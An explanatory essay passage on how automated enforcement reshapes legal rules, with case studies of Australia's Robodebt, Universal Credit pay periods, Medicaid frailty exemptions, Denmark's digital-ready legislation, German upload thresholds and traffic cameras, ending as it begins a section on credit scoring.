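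Mistakes that stop a program from running are easy to catch, but code can also run and be wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both kinds of mistake in a model from January 2024. The model first called a function that didn't exist. It then translated four statements into code, and three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. Those errors came to light only during work on the paper. Four statements are too few to estimate an error rate, and the paper predicts that newer models will do better, but it recommends that people check every translation against test cases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which also uses a model to draft rules from legislation, leaves open whether models can do this reliably.

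Better tools should reduce some of these errors. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) has models fill in a fixed structure of rules, conditions and cross-references to preserve the connections between provisions. That might have helped with the bankruptcy list, but it wouldn't help with the speed limit, because the law doesn't define what counts as one offence and the log doesn't record emergencies. A model that fills such gaps by itself repeats what the West Point students did, and may do so less visibly. An agency could instead use a model to find the gaps, by having it code the same clause many times, running all the versions on real cases, and sending the cases where the results differ to someone with authority to settle them.

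### Accident and intention

A coding error is not necessarily drift. The "beggars" question made nothing easier to check, and an agency that notices such a question can delete it. But dropped exceptions all change practice in the same direction, even if nobody intended it, because the software keeps the measurable part of the rule and loses whatever it can't record.

Replacing a "minimal" standard of living with the poverty line adds a threshold for cases that go through the tool. A programmer can do this without realising it is a policy choice, whereas the law students knew they were simplifying. Baseball's league knew too, and *Inside Baseball* (2026) calls the difference between the written strike zone and the cameras' version a deliberate gap. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts they didn't owe. According to research that Escher and colleagues cite, this involved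 choice as well as error, since the scheme's developers put savings ahead of standards that lawyers and officials had given them.

Only a legislature or whoever owns the policy can amend its text, but programmers can prompt an amendment by reporting that a clause doesn't fit the data.

Testing a program against the law can catch accidental changes if the testers know the law well. It is much less useful against deliberate changes, because once the poverty line is in the specification, a program that applies it will pass every test.

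## Welfare eligibility: the data on hand in place of the fact the law asks about

Welfare eligibility often depends on facts that no agency has on file, such as what someone earned in a particular fortnight or whether an illness prevents them from working. Agencies have tax returns, payroll reports and medical bills instead. Software can check a claim against those records in seconds, so an agency that automates has a strong reason to treat the record as the fact. Governments in Australia, Britain and the United States have all done some of this and been taken to court over it.

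### Robodebt

Australian law used to base unemployment and student payments on what the recipient earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. From July 2015, the Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Explaining a mismatch could require payslips several years old. If the person couldn't explain it, the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as that fortnight's earnings. This method is called *income averaging*.

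Take someone who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing during 13 fortnights on benefit. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system finds A$1,000 of undeclared earnings in every fortnight on benefit. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings makes no difference, and each dollar above that reduces the payment by 50 cents. (These benefit rules are invented and simpler than the real ones.)

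| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The person reported everything correctly but now seems to owe A$5,850. Averaging also took A$13,000 of earnings out of the half of the year they worked, but this doesn't help them because they weren't claiming benefit then.

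Averaging is exact for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Under the invented rules, it also gives the right total for someone who is on benefit all year and always earns between A$100 and A$1,300 a fortnight, because each dollar earned in that range reduces the benefit by 50 cents, whichever fortnight it is assigned to. The large errors occur when people move in and out of work, as people who claim unemployment benefit usually do, so averaging was least reliable for the group it was supposed to check. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

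Over four and a half years, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected only part of that, more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government that took office in 2022 counts more than 500,000 victims (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

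Numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only the debt of the person who had appealed, and the agency went on averaging other people's income. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. It then conceded the case, and the court ruled against it. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. The New Daily values that settlement at A$1.2 billion, though most of it consisted of refunds and cancelled debts.

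The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was lawful, so a programmer misreading the law doesn't explain Robodebt. A sealed chapter, since released, recommended criminal and civil investigations of politicians and public servants, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all are now complete. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, after their lawyers used evidence from the inquiry to challenge the earlier settlement.

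### When the law catches up with the practice

Robodebt changed practice while the text of the law stayed the same, and the courts eventually enforced the text. An older Australian practice, *income apportionment*, ended differently. Payslips often overlap two benefit fortnights, and for many years officials spread the pay evenly over the days on the payslip. Suppose a payslip shows A$700 for 14 days, four of them in one benefit fortnight and ten in the next. Apportionment puts A$200 in the earlier fortnight and A$500 in the later one. If the person worked all their shifts in the last ten days, the correct figures are A$0 and A$700.

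Apportionment is averaging on a much smaller scale, and the errors are usually smaller too. It also had a doubtful legal basis, because the law counted income in the fortnight when the person earned it. In 2025 the Australian parliament made past apportionment lawful, so in this case the law did change to fit what the agency had already been doing.

Robodebt is weaker evidence that automation caused the change. Officials apportioned income from payslips long before it, and a clerk can do the sum by hand. The government also had a practical reason to validate the old decisions, because recalculating them would have required records of individual shifts that many employers and workers no longer had. The convenience of the available data explains the practice well, whether or not a computer was involved.

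A reform that took effect in December 2020 is a better example of rewriting a text to suit automated checking. Since then, Australian law has counted income when the employer pays it instead of when the worker earns it. Payroll software records the date and amount of each payment, and employers now send that information to the tax office each payday. The welfare agency can use it to fill in part of a claimant's report. Claimants also no longer have to work out their earnings before they are paid, a task that had caused many honest mistakes. But the new rule can give wrong results when payday moves.

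### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, has this problem. It sets awards for monthly *assessment periods*, whose dates depend on when each claim began. To calculate an award, it uses the reports that employers send to the tax authority when they pay wages.

Suppose a worker's salary is due on the first of each month, and her assessment periods also start on the first. In 2026, 1 August was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday 31 July. Her July assessment period then contained two salaries and her August period none, although her work and pay had not changed. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers traces the problem to weekends and bank holidays moving the payment date.

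The following month's award doesn't cancel out the difference, because Universal Credit lets some claimants earn a certain amount before it reduces their award. To use invented figures, suppose she earns £1,000 a month, her full award is £1,200, and the system deducts 60 pence for every pound she earns above £300.

| | Payday as usual | Payday moves |
|---|---|---|
| July earnings counted | £1,000 | £2,000 |
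| July award | £780 | £180 |
| August earnings counted | £1,000 | £0 |
| August award | £780 | £1,200 |
| Total award | £1,560 | £1,380 |

She loses £180 because she has used her £300 allowance once instead of twice. She also has to get through a month on an award £600 lower than she expected. A claimant whose award falls to zero may lose less over the two months, or gain, but still goes a month without any benefit.

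Four claimants challenged the calculation, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2020 as *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors*. The government's lawyers argued that Universal Credit depended on automation, that fixed periods gave everyone a clear rule, and that an exception would require either costly software changes or staff correcting awards by hand. This argument is close to the city's reasoning in the street-stall example.

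The court agreed with the department about what the regulations said, so the software, unlike Robodebt's, was applying the text correctly. The claimants still won because, according to Hall's *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, the court held that it was irrational to provide no alternative way of calculating their earnings. The ruling left the automated system in place for everybody else but made the department deal with an error it had been leaving to claimants.

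Three days after the judgment, the minister Will Quince told the House of Commons that his department did not intend to appeal (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2020). New regulations later that year allowed the department to move a monthly salary into another assessment period. When a member of parliament asked about compensation for past losses, the minister replied in writing that the change would apply "in future" (UK Parliament, December 2020).

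Some people had to keep litigating after the Johnson ruling. Four times in 2020, one claimant's award fell to £0.00 because two months' salary was paid in one assessment period (Upper Tribunal, 2023). A lower tribunal decided in August 2021 that the ruling could not help the claimant. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the Upper Tribunal disagreed, set aside all four decisions as unlawful and told the department to make them again.

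The courts have let at least one mismatch between pay cycles and calendar months stand. A worker paid every four weeks is paid 13 times a year, so 11 of her 12 monthly assessment periods contain one payment of 28 days' wages and the other contains two. One such worker earned enough over the year to escape a cap on her benefits, but fell below the monthly threshold in most periods. A High Court judge ruled this way of calculating her earnings irrational in July 2020, but the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2021. So an agency can sometimes lawfully keep a poor proxy, even when it knows who is losing money because of it.

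### Medical codes and frail patients

In Australia and Britain, relying on the available data hurt claimants. But critics of the US government want states to rely on data more when they apply Medicaid's new work requirement. A 2025 law requires many adults aged 19 to 64 to work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for 80 hours a month, or to study at least half-time. It applies mainly to people who qualify through states' extension of Medicaid to more low-income adults, and takes effect nationally on 1 January 2027.

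The law exempts people who are "medically frail". KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, lists five categories:

- people who are blind or disabled
- people with a physical, intellectual or developmental disability that limits everyday activities such as washing or dressing
- people with a substance use disorder
- people with a "disabling" mental disorder
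- people with a "serious or complex" medical condition.

Some of these are standards, since someone has to decide what counts as serious or disabling. But the law also requires states, where possible, to check the data they have before asking anyone for documents. Medicaid agencies have a lot of medical data because hospitals and doctors put a code for each diagnosis and procedure on their bills. A state can list certain codes and exempt anyone whose recent bills contain one of them. The patient doesn't have to fill in a form and may never find out that the state checked.

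Nebraska, which started enforcing the requirement in May 2026, built an index of nearly 300 pages of such codes. The index adds a threshold by turning "medically frail" into a test that software can apply. It will wrongly exempt some people whose illness is under control and who could work. It will also miss frail people who are new to Medicaid and have no bills on file, or whose doctors used a different code. KFF adds that people with mental health conditions or limited physical abilities can be harder to identify from bills.

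On 1 June 2026 the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) issued a rule that a diagnosis alone did not exempt a person from the work requirement. The condition also had to "significantly impair" the person's ability to meet it. States still had to compile lists of codes, but could use them only to find people who might qualify. KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* (2026) notes that a state could no longer exempt everyone with cancer, HIV, Parkinson's disease or multiple sclerosis. In informal meetings, CMS had hinted at a broader definition that states would be free to extend. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that health experts and advocates thought the rule upended months of state work on eligibility software. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that states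 had seven months to build the new systems.

### Why the less automatable test looked harsher

KFF and other critics of the rule thought claimants would be worse off if a doctor or caseworker judged whether they could work than if a program looked up a code. Bills show what treatment someone had, not whether they can hold down a job, so the more individual the assessment, the fewer people a state can exempt automatically. The rest have to prove their case. The argument about drift so far suggests the opposite, that claimants should benefit when more judgement is used.

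New Hampshire had already tried something similar with an earlier work requirement, under which a doctor or other health professional had to declare that the patient was unable to work. KFF reports that people with physical and mental health problems struggled to get exemptions, often because primary care providers resisted signing the forms, which made the providers' discretion less useful to patients.

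Suppose 1,000 people in a state have a diagnosis on the list, and 700 of them are too ill to meet the requirement. The code list exempts all 1,000, which is 300 too many. The stricter test would exempt only those of the 700 who prove they are too ill. If 80% prove it, the other 140 risk losing their insurance. The list is then the better choice for anyone who thinks wrongly losing insurance is more than about 2.1 times as bad as wrongly getting an exemption (300 ÷ 140). If 95% prove it, only 35 sick people are at risk, and the threshold rises to about 8.6. So the case for the list depends heavily on how many people fail to complete the paperwork.

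A diagnosis is only a proxy for being unable to work, and two people with the same code on their bills can be in very different health. The federal government argued from purpose, with the aim of giving priority to Medicaid's "most vulnerable", as quoted in the complaint by the states, led by Massachusetts. CMS also argued that records more than a year old might not reflect a person's current condition, and it declined to write an exhaustive national list of illnesses. Its lawyers argued at an October court hearing that Congress had intentionally left the definition to the administration, according to Law360's *'Substantially Impaired' Main Topic Of Medicaid Rule Hearing*.

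Even under the rule, states would probably have relied on software rather than careful individual judgement. CMS suggested several methods, including algorithms that use billing data to score how severe a person's illness is. KFF observes that states might then use severity as a proxy for the ability to work, though the rule did not explain how. A state could also face financial penalties if auditors found that it had exempted people with little evidence of impairment. That gives officials a reason to prefer a numerical score, which they can show to an auditor, and to set the cut-off high. Each state could therefore have turned the federal standard into a new threshold in its software.

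### The court ruling and the delay

Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued over the rule at the end of June. *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Georgetown CCF, a research centre critical of the rule, argued that CMS was imposing policies that Congress had not enacted. In July, Judge Richard Stearns refused to pause the rule during the case. According to CT Mirror (2026), he noted that the federal government had promised to reimburse states for 90% of certain costs.

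On 29 October Judge Stearns struck down the impairment test. According to Law360's *Judge Rejects Extra Hurdle For Medicaid Frailty Exemption*, he ruled that Congress had not delegated to the executive the question of who is too frail to work. The ruling did not depend on whether codes or doctors make better decisions. But the cost of software did matter to whether the states were entitled to a remedy. ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026) quotes Stearns as finding that they faced "costly and intensive alterations to their eligibility verification systems".

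This is a form of lock-in. Once a state has built its eligibility system around one definition, the expense of rebuilding it becomes an argument against any other definition, even one that might suit the law's purpose better. Here the argument helped people who were ill, but a state could also use it to defend a threshold that hurt them.

Stearns left two of the rule's other limits in place. States must reject evidence of frailty that is more than a year old, and they may accept a person's own word only once in each continuous period of enrolment. Software can easily apply these limits, and they can harm people with lifelong conditions who haven't seen a doctor recently. The ruling also gave the states that sued a six-month stay of enforcement, to allow for errors and delays at the start, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Celebrates Major Victory Blocking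 Implementation Of Unlawful Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Parduhn (2026) pointed out in *Judge strikes down CMS ‘medical frailty’ policy for Medicaid work requirements* that the government could still appeal.

Two weeks later, CMS gave all states the option to wait until July 2027 before refusing or removing anyone for failing the requirement. States that choose to wait must still check whether people meet it from January 2027. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* gives 11 December 2026 as the deadline for choosing to wait. It warns that people will still receive confusing notices and may wrongly conclude that they no longer qualify. Congress could also change the law, since the Democrats who take control of both chambers in January want to roll back the requirement. For now, the start date stands,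 and Burns's *New Medicaid work rules pose challenges for states and enrollees* (2026) still warned in early December of lost coverage and pressure on state budgets.

Before the delay, CMS projected that the requirement would reduce Medicaid enrolment by about 2.3 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Nebraska's first results suggest how that could happen. ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten of the people who were subject to the requirement and due for renewal in July and August qualified. The state refused to renew coverage for 533 people. Only 43 of them, about 8%, had failed to meet the requirement, while most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt. These figures are preliminary, and they don't show how many of the 533 were ill or how many people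 had already avoided filling in a form because of the code list.

### Applying the four tests

The table applies the earlier tests for drift to the main changes in the three countries.

| Change | More measurable? | Came with automation? | Automation a stated reason? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Yes, in practice | Yes | Partly | Saving money |
| Australia's switch to counting pay when received | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fewer reporting mistakes |
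| Universal Credit's assessment periods | Yes | Yes | Yes, in court | Making benefits resemble a monthly salary |
| Nebraska's code list | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the law requires data checks first | Sparing sick people paperwork |
| The federal impairment test | No | Yes | No | A narrower exemption |

Universal Credit provides the best evidence of motive, because the government defended the calculation by citing what an automated system needed. That evidence is stronger for the refusal to make an exception than for the original choice of monthly periods, which ministers also wanted for other reasons. The wish to save money explains much of Robodebt. A clerk with a calculator could do the averaging, but automation let the Australian government apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without an official checking each debt.

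The federal impairment test counts against the claim that automation always makes rules more measurable. CMS wanted a definition that was harder to automate, even while it pushed for more automation. In June, CMS (2026) announced $200 million in grants to modernise state systems and more than $600 million in support from technology companies. In November, CMS urged states to "maximize automated verification", and a senior official argued that nobody should have to track down paperwork when the state's own data show that they qualify. Political aims can evidently outweigh the convenience of a rule that machines can enforce, at least for a while.

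A measurable test can also be the more generous one. Denmark's early pension depends on years in the labour market, so applicants don't have to persuade an official that they are worn out. Whether such a test helps or harms depends partly on whether someone can correct the result, which officials using Australia's aged-care assessment tool are not allowed to do. It also depends on what happens when the data are missing or wrong. Under Robodebt, a person who couldn't produce old payslips was given a debt. In Nebraska, people with a matching code get the exemption, and people without one can try to prove their case another way. In states that accept the delay, no one will lose their insurance in the first half of 2027 for failing to reply, but after that they can.

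## Laws drafted so that they can be automated

Robodebt's designers automated a calculation that the law did not allow, and the courts stopped it years later. Denmark tries to avoid such conflicts by writing laws that can be automated. In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new legislation should be *digital-ready*, meaning that authorities can administer it wholly or partly by computer. According to the Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation*, ministries have had to assess new bills against this aim since 1 July 2018. The agreement also covers the executive orders in which ministers fill in the details. The agreement is a political commitment, and Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt (2025), in *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark*, note that a law that ignores it is still valid.

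### Why Denmark rewrites its rules

The government gave its reasons in Finansministeriet's *Enkle regler, mindre bureaukrati* (2017), a finance ministry paper whose title means "simple rules, less bureaucracy". It expected faster decisions, clearer rights and more uniform treatment of similar cases. It also hoped to save 3 billion kroner (about €400 million) in 2025, which it equated with freeing 7.5 million working hours a year. Software at the land registry already handled about 83% of filings, and most cases took seconds.

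The government also wanted to avoid another failure like EFI, a system for collecting debts owed to public bodies. EFI began operating in 2013, but the authorities stopped its automatic collection two years later because it had collected some debts unlawfully and held faulty data. The ministry blamed much of the failure on the law, which had special rules for many types of debt, and concluded that the rules had to become simpler before a new system could work.

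Parliament later went further, passing a law that lets the tax ministry apply standard assumptions to debts when there is reasonable doubt about the recorded data. The Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) describes this law, which also gave the authorities more time to collect those debts. The alternatives were to give up a lot of money or check several million debts by hand. In effect, parliament adapted the law to a defective database, much as Australia's parliament did when it made past income apportionment lawful.

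### The seven principles

The 2018 agreement calls for simple rules, digital communication with the public, automated case processing, shared concepts and data, secure data handling, use of existing public IT systems, and rules that make fraud and errors easier to detect.

Under the third principle, on automated processing, drafters should use objective criteria where these make sense and no professional judgement is needed. The Agency for Digital Government contrasts "majority of the year", which is open to interpretation, with "more than 250 calendar days per year". Software can check the second phrase against a register, but using it in place of the first changes who qualifies. Read literally, a majority of the year is at least 183 days, so someone who lives in Denmark for 200 days meets the first test and fails the second.

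Under the fourth principle, drafters should use the same definitions and accounting periods as existing public registers. If a law needs a fact that no register holds, they may consider "other similar concepts" for which data exist. This official advice matches the behaviour expected under the drift argument.

The agency accepts that officials need discretion for some decisions, such as how often a child sees a divorced parent, because they have to assess each family individually. For other areas it suggests a compromise in which ministries study past decisions, turn the usual grounds for them into fixed criteria, and keep discretion for a "residual group" of cases that don't fit. Software then decides the common cases, and caseworkers have more time for the difficult ones.

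Parliament took a similar approach in 2020, when it gave a one-off payment of 1,000 kroner to about 2.2 million people on public benefits. Most received the money automatically, and anyone the registers had missed could apply.

In 2017 the finance ministry acknowledged that fixed criteria might treat unusual cases unreasonably, and it too suggested handling them by hand. How much this protects people depends on what happens when they fail the criteria. If an official then looks at their case, as with the one-off payment, the criteria only speed up approvals. But if the software refuses them automatically, hardly anyone may have their case handled by hand.

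### What the government counted

A secretariat of four or five people comments on draft bills. In its first two parliamentary sessions, it responded to 218 of 519 bills. The Agency for Digital Government reports that the share of these bills complying with the automation principle rose from 9% in the first session (118 bills) to 31% in the second (100 bills). This was the largest increase for any of the seven principles.

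However, this is weak evidence of drift because a bill can comply without replacing a standard. A new grant scheme, for example, might have used fixed criteria anyway. The secretariat also did the counting itself. Its first annual report, the Agency for Digital Government's *Ensuring that legislation is digital-ready* (2020), shows that the 9% were bills the secretariat had singled out as good examples. Neither report counts the discretionary provisions that ministries dropped. Nobody seems to have estimated how much Danish legislation was discretionary to begin with, as Gøtze (2024) points out in *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*.

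Some ministries told the agency that the principles had not changed how they prepared laws, but others amended their drafts. In the second session, more than half of the drafters who answered a survey said the secretariat's comments had led to changes, up from about a quarter a year earlier. But the survey was small, and many of the comments only asked for a fuller description of a bill's effects.

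Haste also weakened the policy. Ministries are supposed to send their drafts to the secretariat six weeks before public consultation, but only 22% of drafts arrived on time in the first session and 10% in the second. Ministries whose work involves a lot of discretion found it harder to apply the principles routinely. Older laws went largely untouched, and five of the eight senior officials interviewed for the evaluation said their ministries had not systematically reviewed existing legislation.

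### The early pension

Objective rules can be hard to write even when politicians want them. Before the 2019 election, Denmark's Social Democrats promised to let people with long working lives retire up to three years early. Their campaign featured Arne Juhl, a 59-year-old brewery worker, and Danes still call the scheme the "Arne pension". Applicants would qualify by their years in the labour market, without having to prove they were ill.

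Socialdemokratiet wanted early retirement to be a right. In *En mere retfærdig pension*, its proposal to extend the scheme, the party rejected a system in which people could retire early only by being awarded a pension once their body or mind was worn down. According to Beskæftigelsesministeriet, the employment ministry, the union Krifa opposed a scheme based on rights and wanted better support for people in need. The choice of objective criteria was therefore about dignity as well as administration. But the parties that agreed on the scheme in October 2020 also wanted people to apply online and software to do as much of the processing as possible.

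Under the main rule in 2022, someone who had spent 42 years in the labour market by the age of 61 could retire one year early, while 43 years gave two and 44 gave three. But no register recorded how long everyone had worked since they were 16. The closest substitute was the record of payments into ATP, a compulsory supplementary pension that dates from 1964. From 1978 onwards, for example, an adult who had paid two-thirds of a full year's contribution got credit for a whole year's work.

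ATP payments are a poor proxy for work done by apprentices, self-employed people, parents on leave and Danes who worked abroad. They also leave out many jobs held by teenagers, a serious gap in a pension meant for people who started work young. Parliament wrote separate calculations for these groups, and an executive order added another 64 sections. Røhl and colleagues conclude that rules can't be both simple and objective when they apply to complicated lives.

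Officials struggled with the details too. In one decision covering five cases, the national appeals board corrected the paying agency's reading of the rules in all five. The board uses such decisions to settle points of principle, so they don't show how often the agency made mistakes. In one case the agency had converted earnings from late 1977 into working time at a rate of 36.21 kroner an hour instead of 32.84. The law gives more credit for months with at least 130 hours. Someone who earned 4,300 kroner in a month would have about 131 hours at the right rate but only about 119 at the wrong one.

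Far more applicants than expected needed old records from the National Archives, where staff had to do much of the searching by hand. A tax statement might not show whether income came from wages or benefits. The archives had told the ministry that they could supply the data digitally, but the consultation lasted only two weeks, and the government introduced the bill the day the consultation closed. In November 2021, before the first payments were due, parliament amended the law to let the archives serve pension applicants first, and set aside 12.1 million kroner for the work.

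The rush also made one rule harder to automate. Earnings above certain limits reduce the pension, so the law has to assign earnings to a month. ATP, which runs the system, wanted to use the month in which the income was taxed, because the national income register always shows that month. The ministry agreed but did not correct the bill's explanatory notes, which referred to the month the pay was for. Officials later felt bound by the notes, so software can make only a provisional calculation. Australia, by contrast, changed its law to count pay when it is received instead of when it is earned, which suited its payroll data.

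Denmark kept its needs-based pensions and added the early pension as a new right alongside them, so it did not replace a standard with a rule. The case is more useful as evidence of the drawbacks of machine-enforceable rules. Casey and Niblett predicted that computation would allow rules with many conditions. This law has many conditions, but officials wrote them by hand, and the conditions could not make up for missing or incomplete records.

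### Less room for unusual cases

Gøtze, a law professor in Copenhagen, accepts that digital-ready laws can make administration faster and more uniform, but he fears "squareization", in which laws become too rigid for the variety of people they apply to. Officials who apply a standard can adjust their practice as they learn from cases, whereas parliament has to pass another law to change a fixed rule that turns out badly.

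He also thinks the policy has had too little scrutiny. The agreement did not go through public consultation, as a bill would have, and was not based on an expert report or published research. Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman can criticise how officials apply a law but not how parliament designs it. Ministries must explain any departure from the seven principles, including a decision to keep discretion, but they can remove discretion without saying that they considered keeping it.

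Gøtze's clearest example of lost protection concerns property tax. In 2023 Denmark began sending homeowners preliminary valuations from a new digital system, and many were plainly wrong. These valuations can affect owners' tax, but the law does not let them complain until they receive a final valuation. This is evidence that lawmakers may restrict rights to suit a large automated system. Gøtze supports his broader warning about rigid laws with legal argument and does not test it on a sample of legislation.

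Justesen and Plesner (2018) interviewed 36 Danish public managers for *Fra skøn til algoritme*. *From discretion to algorithms*, the study's English summary, reports that the material portrayed human caseworkers as slow, biased and prone to mistakes. This resembles the change in values that Re and Solow-Niederman predicted, in which discretion comes to look like a source of error. Organisations also had to create more routine work for software, which meant removing parts of the law that called for judgement.

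Some of the work came back in another form, as staff had to correct automated decisions and help people use the self-service systems. Justesen and Plesner did not interview caseworkers, who might have described their own judgement more favourably. The study also appeared in the year the policy took effect, so it can't show how the policy later affected the law.

### Germany's upload filters

Germany used measurable thresholds to protect people from automated enforcement. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, large upload platforms such as YouTube can be liable for their users' infringements unless they make best efforts to obtain licences and keep out works that rights holders have identified. They keep these works out largely with filters that compare uploads with reference files. Copyright law allows quotation and parody, but a filter that detects 12 seconds of a film can't reliably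 tell whether they are part of a review, a parody or an attempt to share the film for free.

The German law on upload platforms, known as the UrhDaG, took effect in August 2021. Section 9 gives its purpose as avoiding disproportionate blocking by automated procedures. It presumes that a user's upload is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- It contains less than half of the other person's work, although pictures may appear whole.
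- It combines that material with other content.
- The use is minor, or the user has marked it as legally permitted.

Section 10 defines a minor use as up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image. The use must also be non-commercial or earn only an insignificant amount. The table applies this definition to some invented uploads. None of them earns money, and in each case the rights holder has asked for the work to be blocked.

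| Upload | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| A review with 12 seconds of a feature film | Publishes it |
| The same 12 seconds with nothing added | May block it, as there is no other content |
| A review with 12 seconds of a 20-second advert | May block it, as it uses more than half |
| A parody with 40 seconds of the film, marked as parody | Publishes it |
| The same parody, unmarked | May block it, after giving the user a chance to mark it |

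When the platform publishes an upload under this presumption, it has to tell the rights holder, who can complain. The platform must have an impartial person decide the complaint within a week. The upload normally stays online until then, though a trusted rights holder can have it blocked sooner if a person has checked the upload and it threatens serious economic harm.

The thresholds don't change what counts as a quotation or a parody, so a ten-second clip can still infringe copyright and a 40-second parody can be legal. They only affect what happens before anyone complains, but if complaints are rare, they determine the outcome of most cases. File size is an especially odd proxy because it depends on how much someone compresses a picture. A photograph that is too large at full quality could pass after the user saves a blurrier copy, though that copy is also less of a threat to sales of the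 original.

Lawmakers openly discussed the role of machines. A 2020 draft included a category of "machine-checkable" permitted uses, with limits of 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes. After rights holders objected, the government lowered the limits and replaced the outright permission with a presumption of permission, which rights holders could challenge. A judge could recognise a parody without a 15-second limit, but judges do not review uploads before they go online. Without the thresholds, a filter might have blocked every match.

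### Cameras that identify the car

Lawmakers made a similar adjustment for traffic cameras decades earlier. A camera can read a number plate, but running a red light is traditionally the driver's offence, and the plate does not show who was driving.

Section 1111-a of New York State's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which dates from 1988, allowed New York City to penalise a car's owner when a camera recorded the car running a red light, as long as the driver had the owner's permission. The penalty is civil and cannot exceed $50, apart from a charge for late payment. It doesn't count as a conviction or go on the owner's driving record, and insurers can't use it. Owners have a defence if they show that the car had been reported stolen, and they don't have to pay if a court has convicted the driver of the same violation.

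The rule is over-inclusive because it penalises people for what someone else did in their car, though they can sue the driver to recover the money. The low penalty limits the harm but also weakens the deterrent. A reckless driver who can afford the fines may collect many without endangering their licence, whereas tickets from police officers would add points to it.

Denmark now uses owner liability in the zones that restrict older diesel lorries, buses and vans in its largest cities. Vehicles used to carry a sticker that officials could check, but the industry wanted it abolished. According to the Agency for Digital Government, cameras now read number plates and check them against a register of each vehicle's age and any particle filter. Because the authorities expected to catch many more offenders, the law that introduced this system also made the owner responsible unless the driver accepts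 responsibility. The agency presents this as a good example of the third principle. Owner liability arguably suits this offence better than running a red light, because an owner can fit a filter but can't control how someone else drives.

### How openly lawmakers made the changes

| Case | Form of drift | How open was the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark's seven principles | Rewritten text, mainly in new laws | Public agreement, but little debate about its effects |
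| Denmark's early pension | None clearly, as a new right joined the needs-based schemes | Objective criteria were an election promise, but the details were rushed |
| Germany's upload thresholds | Added threshold | Published drafts and a dispute over the numbers |
| New York's red-light cameras | Rewritten text, with the driver's offence kept | The statute's title refers to owner liability |
| Denmark's diesel zones | Rewritten text | Parliament approved the cameras and owner liability in the same law |

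All of these changes appear in published laws or policies, so none was hidden as Robodebt's calculation was. Germany's process gave opponents the best opportunity to object, because they could dispute a specific number of seconds, and they got it reduced.

Denmark was open about its general policy, but its effect on any one law is harder to see. Every party signed the agreement, so none had an obvious reason to campaign against it. Gøtze adds that the agency treats the principles mainly as good drafting technique and less as a question of democracy. A member of parliament reading a bill that requires 250 days might not realise that the ministry had considered a discretionary standard instead. If ministries had to describe any discretionary alternative they rejected, members could debate that choice before voting.

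## Credit scoring: from judging the borrower to meeting a score

Germany's government had to publish and defend its 15-second limit, but a private lender can change its test for a loan without asking anyone. Over the past century, lenders in many countries moved from judging whether a borrower was trustworthy to checking whether the borrower's *credit score* was high enough. A credit score is a number that estimates how likely someone is to repay, based on records of how similar people repaid. Lenders began automating this decision decades ago, so economists have a lot of data on it. Software pushed lenders towards scores, but so did investors who began buying the loans without ever meeting the borrowers, and laws against discrimination, which made personal judgement legally risky.

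### How a score becomes a decision

A scoring company starts with a large file of past borrowers and divides them into good and bad, for example by whether they fell 90 days behind within two years. It then fits a statistical model that gives each recorded fact a weight. In the traditional version, called logistic regression, the model has this form:

ln(odds) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Each *x* is a recorded fact, such as the number of late payments, and each *b* is its weight. The company usually converts the result into points. Suppose that 600 points stand for odds of 20 to 1 and that every 20 extra points double the odds:

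score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 20)

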